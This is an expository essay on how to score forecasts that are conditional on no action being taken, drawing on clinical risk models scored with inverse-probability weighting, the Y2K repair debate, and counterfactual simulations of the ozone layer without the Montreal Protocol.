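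The weights make up for the patients who drop out. For each visit, the scorer estimates the chance that a patient with that medical history would stay untreated. If the chances at three visits are 90%, 80% and 50%, the chance of staying untreated throughout is 36%, and the patient's weight is 1/0.36, or about 2.8. The scorer must estimate these chances from the records used for the scoring, because doctors elsewhere may choose different patients to treat.

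The scorer checks *calibration*, whether events happen as often as the forecasts imply, by dividing the weighted share of patients who suffered the event by the average forecast for all patients. A ratio of 1 means the forecasts were right on average, and a lower ratio means they were too high. Because errors can cancel out, the scorer also sorts patients into ten groups by forecast risk and repeats the comparison in each.

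The Brier score becomes

(1/n) Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ)²

where n is the original number of patients, pᵢ is the forecast for patient i, yᵢ is that patient's outcome, and wᵢ is the patient's weight at the time of the event or at the end of the period. The sum covers only patients who kept to the strategy until then.

### Testing the method on simulated patients

Keogh and Van Geloven tested the procedure in 1,000 simulations, each with 3,000 patients and five visits. A health marker affected both the patients' risk and their chance of starting treatment, and about half of the patients started at some point. They also simulated the same patients without any treatment, which gave the true score for the no-treatment forecasts. They compared weighting with the simpler method of keeping only patients who were never treated.

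| Ratio of observed to forecast events | True | Untreated patients only | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 1.002 | 1.145 | 1.002 |
| Model that overstates the risk | 0.858 | 0.973 | 0.857 |

The simpler method made the accurate model appear to understate the risk, and made the model that overstated the risk look almost accurate. Weighting gave almost exactly the right result for both models.

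The simpler method found too many events here, whereas in the sepsis example it found too few. A simulated patient who had the event in the first year could not start treatment later, and so stayed in the untreated group. A patient who remained well might start treatment in the third year and be excluded. A scorer therefore can't correct the simpler method by assuming that untreated patients are always safer.

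Keogh and Van Geloven also deliberately broke the method's assumptions. This biased the weighted results, but they were still closer to the truth than the simpler method's in 58 of 64 comparisons. In a second set of simulations, where treatment had a stronger effect, they were closer in 52 of 64. This is a good reason to prefer weighting, but a scorer who uses it could still be badly wrong when the assumptions fail.

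### What the weights cannot correct

The method assumes that the records include every reason for treatment that also affects the outcome. Suppose half of the severe patients look especially ill, which doctors notice but don't write down. Without treatment, 80% of these patients would go into shock, compared with 40% of the other severe patients. Doctors treat 96% of the first group and 64% of the second, so they still treat 80% of severe patients overall. That leaves 100 severe patients untreated. Only 10 of them look especially ill, and 44 of the 100 go into shock. Weighting then gives a no-action risk of 32% for all 1,000 patients, so the correct forecast of 40% looks too high.

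It is impossible to tell from the records whether this has happened. *Making predictions under interventions*, a study of heart disease risk in New Zealand, calls checking such forecasts an unresolved challenge because they depend on assumptions that nobody can verify.

The method also needs some untreated patients of every kind. If doctors treat 499 of the 500 severe patients, the one untreated patient has a weight of 500. The estimated no-action risk is then about 60% if that patient goes into shock and about 10% if not. If doctors treat all 500, the scorer has no evidence about how severe patients do without treatment. A trusted model can cause this problem if a hospital treats everyone whose forecast is above 50%, because there are then no untreated patients to check those forecasts against. Keogh and Van Geloven advise scoring a strategy only if a large enough group of patients followed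 it.

Finally, the scorer has to model the doctors' decisions correctly, and one patient's treatment must not affect another patient's outcome. The second condition often fails for infectious diseases, because treating one person can protect others.

### Results on real patients

Researchers have seldom made this kind of check. Keogh and Van Geloven cite a 2021 review that found 13 studies of forecasts under specified treatments, none of which had assessed how well the forecasts performed.

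Keogh and Van Geloven applied their method to 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list for liver transplants between 2014 and 2019. Donor livers are scarce, so many patients who needed one went without for long periods, which provides untreated cases for scoring the forecasts. The models forecast the risk that a patient would die or become too ill to stay on the list within three years. This risk averaged 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The ratio of observed to forecast events was 0.983 without a transplant and 1.060 with one, so both sets of forecasts were close on average. The test used records from the same registry they had used to build the models, so the models might do less well elsewhere.

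Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario*, used a related method on 710 men with prostate cancer in Turin, 302 of whom had their prostate removed within six months of diagnosis. They estimated each man's monthly chances of the cancer spreading and of dying from something else, then simulated 7,090 men who never had the operation. A model that left out surgery predicted the spread of cancer well in this simulated group. It had appeared to understate the risk when they tested it only on the 408 real men who did not have the operation.

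This is weaker evidence than the liver study. The cancer spread in only 48 of the real men, and Zugna and colleagues point out that the simulated men don't provide an independent test, because the simulation used the same records as the model. Men who had surgery had a 61% lower rate of death from other causes, even after adjustment for age and recorded illnesses. Removing a prostate is unlikely to have that effect. Surgeons more likely chose men who were healthier in ways the records missed. If so, the simulation probably gives the wrong risks for what would happen if no one had surgery.

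The method had more serious problems in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which used the records of 4 million British patients to forecast cardiovascular disease over ten years. One of the paper's models appeared well calibrated in a test that accepted its assumptions about drug effects, but miscalibrated under Keogh and Van Geloven's method, which doesn't rely on them. However, a few patients had enormous weights, so the second result depended on a small fraction of the sample. When Sperrin and colleagues estimated the effects of treatment under the method's assumptions, the effects came out in the wrong direction. They concluded that the data supported neither the assumption about recorded reasons nor the one about untreated patients of every kind, so the apparent miscalibration is weak evidence against the model. Other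 scorers could run the same check where clinical trials have already measured a treatment's effect, and weights that fail to reproduce that effect shouldn't be used to judge a forecast.

### When a model stays accurate because it does harm

Hospitals that don't use these methods may just check whether a model stays accurate. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show why this can mislead them. They use a common measure, the *AUC*, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who suffers the event than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

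In the paper's main example, a cancer centre has been giving radiotherapy to all its dying patients and decides to limit it to those likely to live longest. It uses a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. Without it, they die even sooner, and the model separates them from the other patients more clearly than before.

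The table compares this case with a hospital that starts treating severe sepsis patients after previously treating nobody. The risks are illustrative, and the two groups in each case are the same size.

| Change in treatment | Risk before | Risk after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy withdrawn from patients with fast-growing tumours | Fast 60%, slow 40% | Fast 80%, slow 40% | 0.60 | 0.71 |
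| Treatment given to severe sepsis patients | Severe 60%, mild 20% | Severe 30%, mild 20% | 0.71 | 0.57 |

If a hospital judged the models by AUC alone, it would keep the one that shortened lives and drop the one that prevented half the cases of shock among severely ill patients.

Retraining can make a harmful forecast worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that refuses ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. ECMO is a form of life support in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood. The model predicts a 9% chance for one group of transplant patients, so they don't receive ECMO and they die. After retraining on those deaths, the model predicts a zero chance for that group.

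A falling AUC can reflect harm to patients as well as benefit. If a hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only high-risk patients, the AUC may fall because low-risk patients do worse without treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that scorers can tell benefit from harm if they know whom the hospital treated before, whom it treats now and whether the AUC rose or fell. But their proof covers only a simple case, in which the model divides patients into two groups and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one.

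They also proved, for the same simple case, that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has made no difference to patients' outcomes. If severe patients had a 60% risk both before and after, either the hospital didn't change their treatment or the change had no effect.

A vendor could also use these results to excuse a bad model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a widely used commercial sepsis model may have performed poorly in an outside test partly because doctors acted on its warnings, although they acknowledge that it may simply have worked badly in a new setting. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend recording how often doctors follow a model's advice. If doctors rarely follow it, the vendor can't claim that their response prevented the predicted cases of shock. Even if they usually do, the vendor still has to show that the treatment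 works.

Both groups regard a cluster-randomised trial as the best test of whether using a model helps patients. Researchers randomly choose which wards or hospitals receive the model, then compare patients' outcomes. Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. They also measure the effect of using the forecasts, not the risk without treatment that weighting estimates, because doctors without the model still treat many of their patients.

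## Comparing the prepared with the unprepared: Y2K

Hospital records include untreated patients because doctors decide on treatment one patient at a time. The Y2K computer fault reached every country on the same night, and the closest equivalent to untreated patients was the countries, firms and schools that had made few repairs. Very little went wrong there, and economists and engineers have argued ever since about whether that means the warnings were false.

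### The fault and the forecasts

From the 1960s, programmers saved expensive storage by recording years with two digits, so that 1998 became 98. Programs could work out ages and check expiry dates by comparing two-digit years, until the current year became 00. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes payroll software at Berlin's German Opera that treated children born in 1995 as 95-year-olds and withheld family subsidies from their parents. The thorough repair was to add the missing digits everywhere. A cheaper repair left the data unchanged and altered the program to read 00 to 19, for example, as 2000 to 2019.

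People used "Y2K" for three forecasts. One was that business software, such as payroll and billing systems, would make errors. Another was that embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, power stations and medical equipment, would fail. The most serious was that so many systems would fail at once that electricity, telephones and banking would collapse.

Some forecasters predicted collapse unconditionally. In March 1998 the software author Ed Yourdon wrote that New York, Chicago and other cities would resemble Beirut in January 2000, and that the US government "will fail on 1/1/2000. Period." The computer scientist Peter Norvig, who quotes the passage, adds that Yourdon softened his position in October 1999.

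In July 1998 Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank Securities, put the chance of a severe global recession at 70%, according to American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause* (1998). He still hoped that a crash repair programme would reduce the damage, but he no longer had any confidence that there was time to avoid a recession. His 70% is therefore most naturally read as an unconditional forecast that already allowed for the repairs he expected.

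Kelley (1998), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, had separated the two kinds of forecast a few months earlier. In *Mr. Kelley discusses the Year 2000 issue*, he told senators that some of the frightening scenarios would be plausible if people ignored the problem, and then said, "But it is not being ignored." He thought a deep recession was "probably a stretch".

The most detailed forecasts came from GartnerGroup, a technology research firm that surveyed 15,000 companies and government agencies in 87 countries. Its research director, Lou Marcoccio, presented them to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem in October 1998 (*Small Businesses to Global Corporations*, 1999). He sorted countries and industries into four groups and predicted that 15%, 33%, 50% and 66% of their companies, respectively, would have at least one "mission critical" failure, one likely to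 interrupt business. Computerworld New Zealand's *Japan China face Y2K crunch* gives Gartner's worldwide figure as about 40%. Marcoccio expected only one embedded controller in 100,000 to fail. He forecast isolated, minor power cuts in the United States and widespread, moderate ones in the least prepared countries.

Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said that Y2K could deliver a devastating blow to the world economy if Gartner was right "and nothing is done in the 450 days remaining". Marcoccio had not included the condition that nothing would be done. The opposite happened with the Ebola projection, when officials and journalists dropped a condition that the modellers had written down.

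By February 1999 the committee was calmer. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), it judged a prolonged nationwide blackout unlikely and said it had no data suggesting a national collapse. But it expected some disruption, possibly significant, and worse trouble abroad.

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, gave the forecasts that are easiest to score. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) reports telling a university seminar in July 1998 that the chance of serious national disruption in Britain was 5%, of lesser but significant disruption 15%, of disruption caused by business failures overseas 60%, and of no measurable economic damage 20%.

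### The case that most of the money was wasted

John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had been a public sceptic before 2000, makes the fullest case against the repairs in *The Y2K scare* (2005). He cites estimates that Australia spent A$12 billion and the world as much as US$500 billion. He accepts that a few critical systems needed repair in advance, but for everything else he recommends "fix on failure", which means repairing systems only after they break.

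His main evidence comes from places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and a British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year. Eastern Europe had almost ignored the problem. None of these places had serious trouble. Small firms and schools that had made no repairs reopened in January with few problems, if any. There were many of them. The Senate committee had cited a survey in which more than 40% of America's 14 million small businesses planned to do nothing.

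Quiggin also argues that failures should have started before 2000, because many programs handle future dates and many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999. He cites a Gartner estimate that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, he says, the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero.

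The 35% may be too high. Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (April 1999) reported that Gartner expected 25% of errors in 1999 and 55% in 2000. The argument hardly changes, because the ratio between the two years is still about two to one. But an estimate of zero is too confident. If critical failures occur independently and the expected number for 1999 was three, the chance of seeing none was e⁻³, or about 5%. Seeing none in 1999 therefore makes an expected number much above three unlikely for that year, which on Gartner's April figures means no more than about seven in 2000. This is good evidence against a wave of failures in business software. It has almost no bearing on embedded chips, because Marcoccio expected most of the few chip failures to come within seconds of midnight on 1 January 2000.

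Finally, Quiggin argues that repair after failure was cheap. He quotes the US President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which reported that over 70% of companies had already had Y2K glitches before 1 January 2000 and that the public had noticed almost none of them. If companies could fix these faults without inconveniencing anyone, most other repairs could also have waited until something failed.

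That holds only for faults that somebody notices. Thomas describes software, used in nine British hospitals, that worked perfectly for a decade and then miscalculated women's ages from January 2000. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome, and nobody realised until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of affected babies. Fix on failure works much better for a ticket machine that jams than for a program that keeps producing plausible wrong answers.

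### Three replies, and Quiggin's answers

Defenders of the repairs reply first that late starters reused other people's work. In 1996 experts put the cost of repair at $1 to $2 per line of code and expected it to exceed $4 by 1998. It instead fell to a few pennies as automated tools improved, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts under United Nations auspices. Early starters had also found out which embedded devices were at risk, so late starters could go straight to those. The Conversation goes further, saying that the efforts of those who prepared protected those who didn't.

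Italy seems to have been better prepared than its government knew. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, reports that when Italy's coordinator began checking with the main utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies had apparently been working with the utilities directly, and nobody had told the government.

Quiggin answers that borrowing fixes doesn't fit the original story, in which experts had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia didn't borrow other countries' fixes if Italy could. His first objection is weaker, because once an engineer had tested one model of controller, everyone else who owned that model could use the result. Factories that had written their own control programs still had to test them, though. As for Australia, a small country probably could have saved money by waiting, but countries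 could not all have waited for one another.

Another reply is that many failures went unreported. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), says that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Canada, officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had reported many there. Umpleby adds that the American monitoring centre set a threshold for "reportable failures", which few incidents met because staff fixed them quickly. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Bennett said that many people abroad had kept quiet out of embarrassment.

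Quiggin counts a fault that someone mends before outsiders notice as a success for fix on failure, and he is right about most such faults. Hidden failures can help support the forecast that business software would make many errors, but not a forecast of blackouts or recession, because nobody could have hidden those.

The remaining reply is that less prepared countries depended less on computers. The Cooperation Center used telephone lines as a rough measure of how many digital systems a country had. Thomas reports that the United States spent $195 per line in 1999, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. Quiggin calls the argument absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere, and adds that countries relying on older mainframes should have suffered most. His objection to the claim about dependence is fair, but the spending figures also weaken his own comparison, because a country that spent half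 as much per line as the United States had still made some preparations.

### What a comparison between countries measures

Suppose that two countries have identical computers, and that the losses each would suffer are as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Losses to one country | If other countries repair | If nobody else repairs |
|---|---|---|
| It repairs its own systems | 3 | 20 |
| It makes no repairs | 5 | 100 |

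Where most countries made repairs, a scorer who compares a country that did with one that didn't sees losses of 3 and 5. The difference of 2 is what a country gains from its own repairs when others are making theirs. The no-action forecast concerns the loss of 100, which this comparison doesn't measure. The scorer would see the same 3 and 5 if the right-hand column contained 4 and 6, so they can't tell from the comparison whether the danger was grave or trivial.

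Statisticians call this problem *spillover* because treating one case changes the outcome in another. The comparison still answers Quiggin's question about Australia. If a country's own repairs cost more than 2, it would have done better to wait, as long as the other countries made their repairs.

Countries also chose how much to prepare. The Cooperation Center says the early starters were the countries that depended most on technology, just as doctors treat the patients who look most ill. The weighting that corrects for this in hospitals works only if some cases of every kind go untreated, and it would be hard to find a large bank that did nothing to prepare.

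A scorer can look for cases that other people's fixes didn't reach. Small firms and schools that did nothing are better evidence than Italy, because they gained nothing from patches they never installed. Their experience suggests that the fault did little damage to small organisations' own computers, but it doesn't show what would have happened if their banks or power companies had also done nothing.

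Anderson's survey of Cambridge University has the same limit. The university had more than 150 departments, colleges and institutes, which treated patients, ran particle accelerators and catered for students. They reported no fault that would have seriously affected the university's work if nobody had found it before January 2000. If an electronic door lock failed, for example, someone could fit a metal one in half an hour. Anderson concluded that most of the preparation had been wasted and that small business owners who did nothing had probably acted rationally.

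But his finding leaves out the systems that manufacturers had already patched, including all the major capital equipment affected. The survey is therefore good evidence that the university's own effort achieved little. It can't show what would have happened if the manufacturers had also done nothing.

### Systems that met the date early

Engineers could avoid the spillover problem by setting an unrepaired system's clock forward and watching what happened. Thomas reproduces several results that the Cooperation Center had collected by 1999.

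In mid-1997 Chrysler shut down its Sterling Heights assembly plant and turned the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system then stopped working and wouldn't let anyone in or out. The time clocks failed as well, so the company couldn't have paid its staff.

Kraft, the food company, tested 832 programmable controllers, the small computers that run production lines. Of these, 83 used dates, and about three of those (4%) had problems with dates in 2000, or 0.4% of all the controllers. A single failure could still matter, because Kraft would have had to stop the process and perhaps destroy the food.

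A date error did shut down an aluminium plant on 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year. Each day, the plant's software subtracted the day of the year from 366, and it accepted only positive answers. That day the answer was zero, and the whole control system shut down, which damaged equipment and delayed production. The account places the plant in Western Australia in one sentence and in New Zealand in another. New Zealand is more likely, because staff warned a sister plant in Tasmania in time to override the same fault, and midnight reaches Tasmania before Western Australia.

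The aluminium plant is weaker evidence about Y2K than the Chrysler trial, because its fault had nothing to do with two-digit years. Its failure does show that an error in date arithmetic could stop heavy industry, which some sceptics doubted. The Chrysler trial involved the two-digit fault, but it covered only one plant, and companies had more reason to talk about trials that produced surprises. Kraft's result is the most useful for estimating a failure rate, because the company counted the controllers that worked as well as those that didn't.

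Trials like these show what an unrepaired machine does, but not how quickly people would have got it working again or what would have happened if thousands of other plants had stopped that morning. Anderson offers some evidence about recovery. In the early 1990s an IRA bomb at Bishopsgate in London wiped out the computer systems of hundreds of firms, and some banks lost access to their data for days, yet nobody reported a firm going out of business. But those firms could rely on a country that was still working, so their recovery doesn't show what would happen in a general collapse.

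### Scoring the forecasts

The forecast of widespread errors in business software was accurate. According to figures cited by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 37% of a group of 128 large American companies had had date problems by March 1998, up from 7% three months earlier. Visa found that 10% of its card machines couldn't handle cards expiring after 1999. The trials and early failures support the forecast that many more errors would have occurred if no one had acted, but they don't support any particular estimate of the cost.

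Gartner's forecast of mission-critical failures at about 40% of companies was almost certainly much too high, although nobody counted the failures. Umpleby reports that only 4% of the failures discussed at a conference of Y2K managers in January 2000 had caused significant interruptions. The repairs may explain why the forecast was wrong, but it still counts as an error because it was unconditional. When 15 months remained and 23% of companies hadn't started, Marcoccio said that a mid-sized organisation needed 30 months to repair its critical systems. Repair then became much faster and cheaper than he had assumed.

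In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 found a failure rate of 0.001%, according to the Senate committee's final report. Marcoccio mentioned a published estimate of 30 billion chips worldwide. With that many chips, the expected rates would mean 600 million to 900 million failures, and the tested rate would mean 300,000. Marcoccio's forecast of one in 100,000, or 0.001%, matched the later tests.

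The forecast of 2% to 3% was therefore wrong, and repairs don't explain the error, because replacing a faulty chip prevents a failure but doesn't change how many unrepaired chips fail a test. Kraft's rate was far higher than 0.001%, perhaps because a controller is a whole device and factory equipment uses dates more than most chips do. The Cooperation Center says that even where chips failed, the result was often missing management information rather than a loss of service.

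**Simultaneous collapse.** As unconditional forecasts, the predictions of collapse failed. Yourdon's "will fail" amounts to a probability of 100% and scores 1, the worst possible. The Senate committee's expectation in February 1999 that the country would avoid a long national blackout was correct. Gartner was right to expect no serious power cuts in the United States and wrong to expect widespread ones in the least prepared countries. Yardeni and Anderson gave probabilities:

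| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yardeni: severe global recession caused by Y2K | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Anderson: serious national disruption | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Anderson: lesser but significant disruption | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| Anderson: disruption from failures overseas | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Anderson: no measurable economic damage | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |

Anderson's four scores add up to 1.025, which is worse than the 0.75 he would have scored by giving each possibility 25%. He was right that serious national disruption was unlikely, but he greatly overestimated the danger from abroad. His warnings may have helped to reduce that danger, since he had helped persuade the Foreign Office to survey other countries' readiness, and the prime minister then raised the subject at summits. The forecast might therefore have been partly self-defeating, but he would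 still have to show that the speeches led to repairs and that the repairs prevented failures. By December 1999, after the Cambridge survey, he expected that many things might break but few would matter, which was much closer to what happened.

The no-action version of this forecast is harder to judge. In a January 2000 interview that Quiggin quotes, John Koskinen, who led the American government's effort, said experts had convinced him that the world as we knew it would have ended if nobody had done any further work in the previous two years. The condition is unusually clear because it sets a date and allows for the work done before then. But nobody can observe that world, and neither the early trials nor the comparison with Italy closely resembles it.

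Thomas notes that systems turned out to be less dependent on one another than people had feared, which would have limited the damage even without repairs. But Thomas also notes that the largest companies had put great effort into mending the connections between their systems, which may partly explain why there was no chain reaction. There is good evidence that ignoring the fault would have caused serious trouble in many places, but only weak evidence that it would have caused a collapse.

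### Who risked being blamed

Quiggin thinks incentives explain why so few people questioned the repairs. Someone who argued for fix on failure would gain a little if it saved money but be blamed if anything broke, whether or not Y2K was the cause. Someone who argued for repairing everything risked little, because they could always credit a quiet New Year to the repairs. The threat of lawsuits strengthened these incentives in English-speaking countries, where a company that had knowingly left a fault in place could expect little sympathy from a jury.

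A scorer should therefore give little weight to the success that repairers claimed afterwards, and more to tests they ran before the date, when a bad result could still have surprised them. The repairs may still have been necessary, since people can have a selfish reason to recommend something useful. Thomas, who led Deloitte's Y2K business, has an interest in the repairs having mattered, and Quiggin has a reputation as a sceptic to protect. In *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years later, Quiggin observed that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

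Governments did little to settle the question. Australia's official account of the programme was 17 pages long and did not try to compare costs with benefits. Phillimore and Davison's *A precautionary tale* (2002) found that the most common defence of the spending was that it had been worthwhile "just to be on the safe side". That may be a good reason to buy insurance, but it does not help a scorer estimate how large the danger was.

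On 3 January 2000, Yardeni told a conference call that if the next few days stayed fairly smooth, "I'll say I was wrong," according to IndustryWeek's *Economist Yardeni Concedes Y2K-Related Recession Unlikely* (2005). He had said beforehand that he hoped the repairs would help, and he could have credited them instead.

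## Simulating the world without the response: ozone

Engineers preparing for Y2K could set the clock forward on an unrepaired machine and see what broke. No such test is possible for the ozone layer, which shields life from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The chemicals that damage it spread through the whole atmosphere, so no region can show what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that controlled them. Researchers have to simulate that outcome.

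### How CFCs destroy ozone

The most important of these chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. Almost nothing breaks CFCs down until air currents carry them into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and then loses it to a free oxygen atom:

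Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom can then repeat the cycle, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Over Antarctica, the winter cold also forms clouds in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn inactive chlorine compounds into forms that destroy ozone rapidly when sunlight returns in spring.

CFCs also last a long time. Let C be the amount of a CFC in the atmosphere, E the amount emitted each year and τ the average lifetime of a molecule. Each year the amount changes by

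E − C/τ

so if emissions are constant, it rises until it reaches Eτ. The lifetime of CFC-12, one of the commonest, is over 100 years, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), which the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration produces with United Nations agencies. If τ is 100 years and the air starts clean, 20 years of constant emissions bring C to 18% of its final level. Halving emissions at that point would halve the final level, but C would still keep rising. If emissions stopped altogether, 82% of the CFC would still be there 20 years later.

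### The forecasts before the treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed in *Nature* in 1974 that CFCs destroy ozone. They estimated that the molecules could last 40 to 150 years and that concentrations could reach 10 to 30 times their 1974 levels. The US National Academy of Sciences then published a series of estimates of how much of the world's ozone would eventually disappear if emissions stayed roughly constant.

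| Year of report | Eventual loss of global ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 2% to 20%, most likely about 7% |
| 1979 | About 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5% to 9% |
| 1984 | 2% to 4% |

The estimates changed largely because chemists remeasured reaction speeds. In 1984 a sceptic could reasonably have said that the danger shrank each time scientists reassessed it. The estimates were no-action forecasts with an unusually clear condition, because a scorer can compare an assumed emission rate with production figures. Emissions later fell far below the assumed rate, so the condition was not met.

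In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by roughly a third since the 1960s. The models had not predicted such a large loss. They included reactions between gases but not the reactions on cloud particles, so they missed the place and season in which CFCs did the most damage.

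The early forecasts for Antarctica were therefore much too mild, and a scorer can establish this without a counterfactual. The global figures are harder to judge. NOAA's 2022 assessment put ozone in 2017–2020 about 2% below its 1964–1980 average across most of the world, and about 5% below it in the southern mid-latitudes. Ozone loss had reached the bottom of the 1984 range even though governments had cut emissions, which suggests the 1984 estimate was too low. Nobody can tell whether the 1979 estimate of 16.5% was too high or too low, because emissions did not stay constant for long enough.

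### What brought about the treaty

The early forecasts clearly prompted some of the response. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries followed, years before anyone reported the Antarctic hole. These governments based their decisions on only the theory and the forecasts.

The treaty is a harder case. In March 1985, two months before the British paper appeared, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate but not to cut anything. They agreed to the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, wrote in his memoir *Ozone Diplomacy* that the negotiators set the hole aside because nobody had yet proved what caused it. NASA released the aircraft measurements that tied the hole to chlorine about two weeks after the signing. Benedick was in a good position to know, but the diplomats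 had all heard about the hole, and it would be surprising if it had no effect on them.

The 1987 text also did much less than people now credit it with. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, but CFCs last so long that chlorine would have kept building up under those limits. Governments agreed to a full phase-out in amendments of 1990 and 1992, by which time scientists had established the cause of the ozone hole. Much of the eventual protection was therefore a response to observed damage rather than to forecasts of future damage.

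The prospect of substitutes also made a treaty easier to accept, but expecting a treaty gave companies a reason to develop them. DuPont, the largest producer, had let its research on substitutes lapse in the early 1980s, and in 1986 it said it could have some ready in about five years if regulation created a market.

The ozone forecasts were thus partly self-defeating. Even when it was the ozone hole that alarmed governments, they knew which chemicals to restrict because Molina and Rowland had already worked out the chemistry. That is a reason to value their theory, but it doesn't show that the Academy's percentages persuaded anyone.

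### Simulating the world avoided

The best-known attempt to simulate a world without the response is *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, by Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009). They began by assuming that nobody ever regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and that production grew by 3% a year. From this they calculated how much of each chemical would be in the air in each future year.

They then put those amounts into a model that calculates the atmosphere's chemistry, temperature and winds together. The three have to be linked because ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight. When ozone disappears, the air cools and the winds change, which alters how fast the remaining ozone disappears.

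In the simulation, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Polar ozone holes lasted all year. In the 2050s, the lower stratosphere over the tropics became cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole, and the ozone there collapsed within about five years. By 2060, summer levels of skin-burning ultraviolet radiation had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

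The blog post *It's official* points out that the simulation didn't let the extra CFCs warm the sea surface, even though CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases.

*The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young, Harper and colleagues, 2021) extended the simulation to plants. The team also assumed 3% annual growth in CFC use, according to UKCEH's *Ban on CFCs protects plants ability to mitigate climate change*. They used one model to calculate ozone and ultraviolet radiation, then others to calculate how much the radiation would damage plants and how much less carbon the plants and soil would store. By about 2100, plants took up 15% as much carbon as in a simulation with the treaty, Young told Eos.

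Young and colleagues estimated that the lost carbon storage would add 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air by the end of the century, causing 0.5 to 1.0 °C of warming. According to Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance*, the total extra warming would be 2.5 °C, with most of the rest coming from the CFCs themselves. The estimate for plants is less certain than the one for ozone because it depends both on the ozone simulation and on how forests would respond to levels of ultraviolet radiation that no forest has experienced.

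### The circularity objection

A sceptic can object that these simulations assume what they are supposed to show. The forecasters said that chlorine would destroy the ozone layer. To test that forecast, scientists run a model in which chlorine destroys ozone, add a great deal of chlorine, and find that the ozone disappears. The man who scattered powder to keep tigers away could likewise write a simulation in which tigers are nearby and only powder deters them, and in it tigers would appear in his street as soon as he stopped.

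The objection is right that the simulated disaster is no evidence for the theory that produced it. But the same models also simulate the world in which governments did cut emissions, and scientists can compare those results with measurements. The tiger man could likewise test his model by looking for tigers in places without powder. Ozone scientists can check separately whether emissions produce the expected amount of chlorine and whether chlorine destroys the expected amount of ozone.

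Ozone scientists measure chlorine in the air directly, and chemists measure reaction speeds in laboratories. This puts ozone scientists in a better position than the CDC researchers who had to infer from the case curve itself how many Ebola patients were isolated.

### Checking the chlorine

Between 2016 and 2020, chlorine from controlled substances in the lower atmosphere fell by about 15 parts per trillion a year. According to the 2022 edition of the assessment, this was close to the 2018 edition's projection. By 2020, total chlorine entering the stratosphere had fallen 11.5% from its 1993 peak. Long-lived chemicals should decline slowly like this once emissions drop.

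The four-year projection was an easy test, because extending the recent trend would probably have worked about as well. A much harder, unplanned test came in 2018, when Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists might have misjudged how quickly the atmosphere removes CFC-11, or someone might have been making it in secret.

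Monitoring stations in the region traced at least half of the unexpected CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Global emissions then dropped to about 45,000 tonnes in both 2019 and 2020, and the fall in eastern China accounts for roughly 60% (± 30 percentage points) of the decrease. Scientists had used the model to infer emissions that no government had reported, and independent measurements then located a large share of them. If the model had been wrong about how CFC-11 leaves the atmosphere, investigators would probably have been looking for sources that didn't exist.

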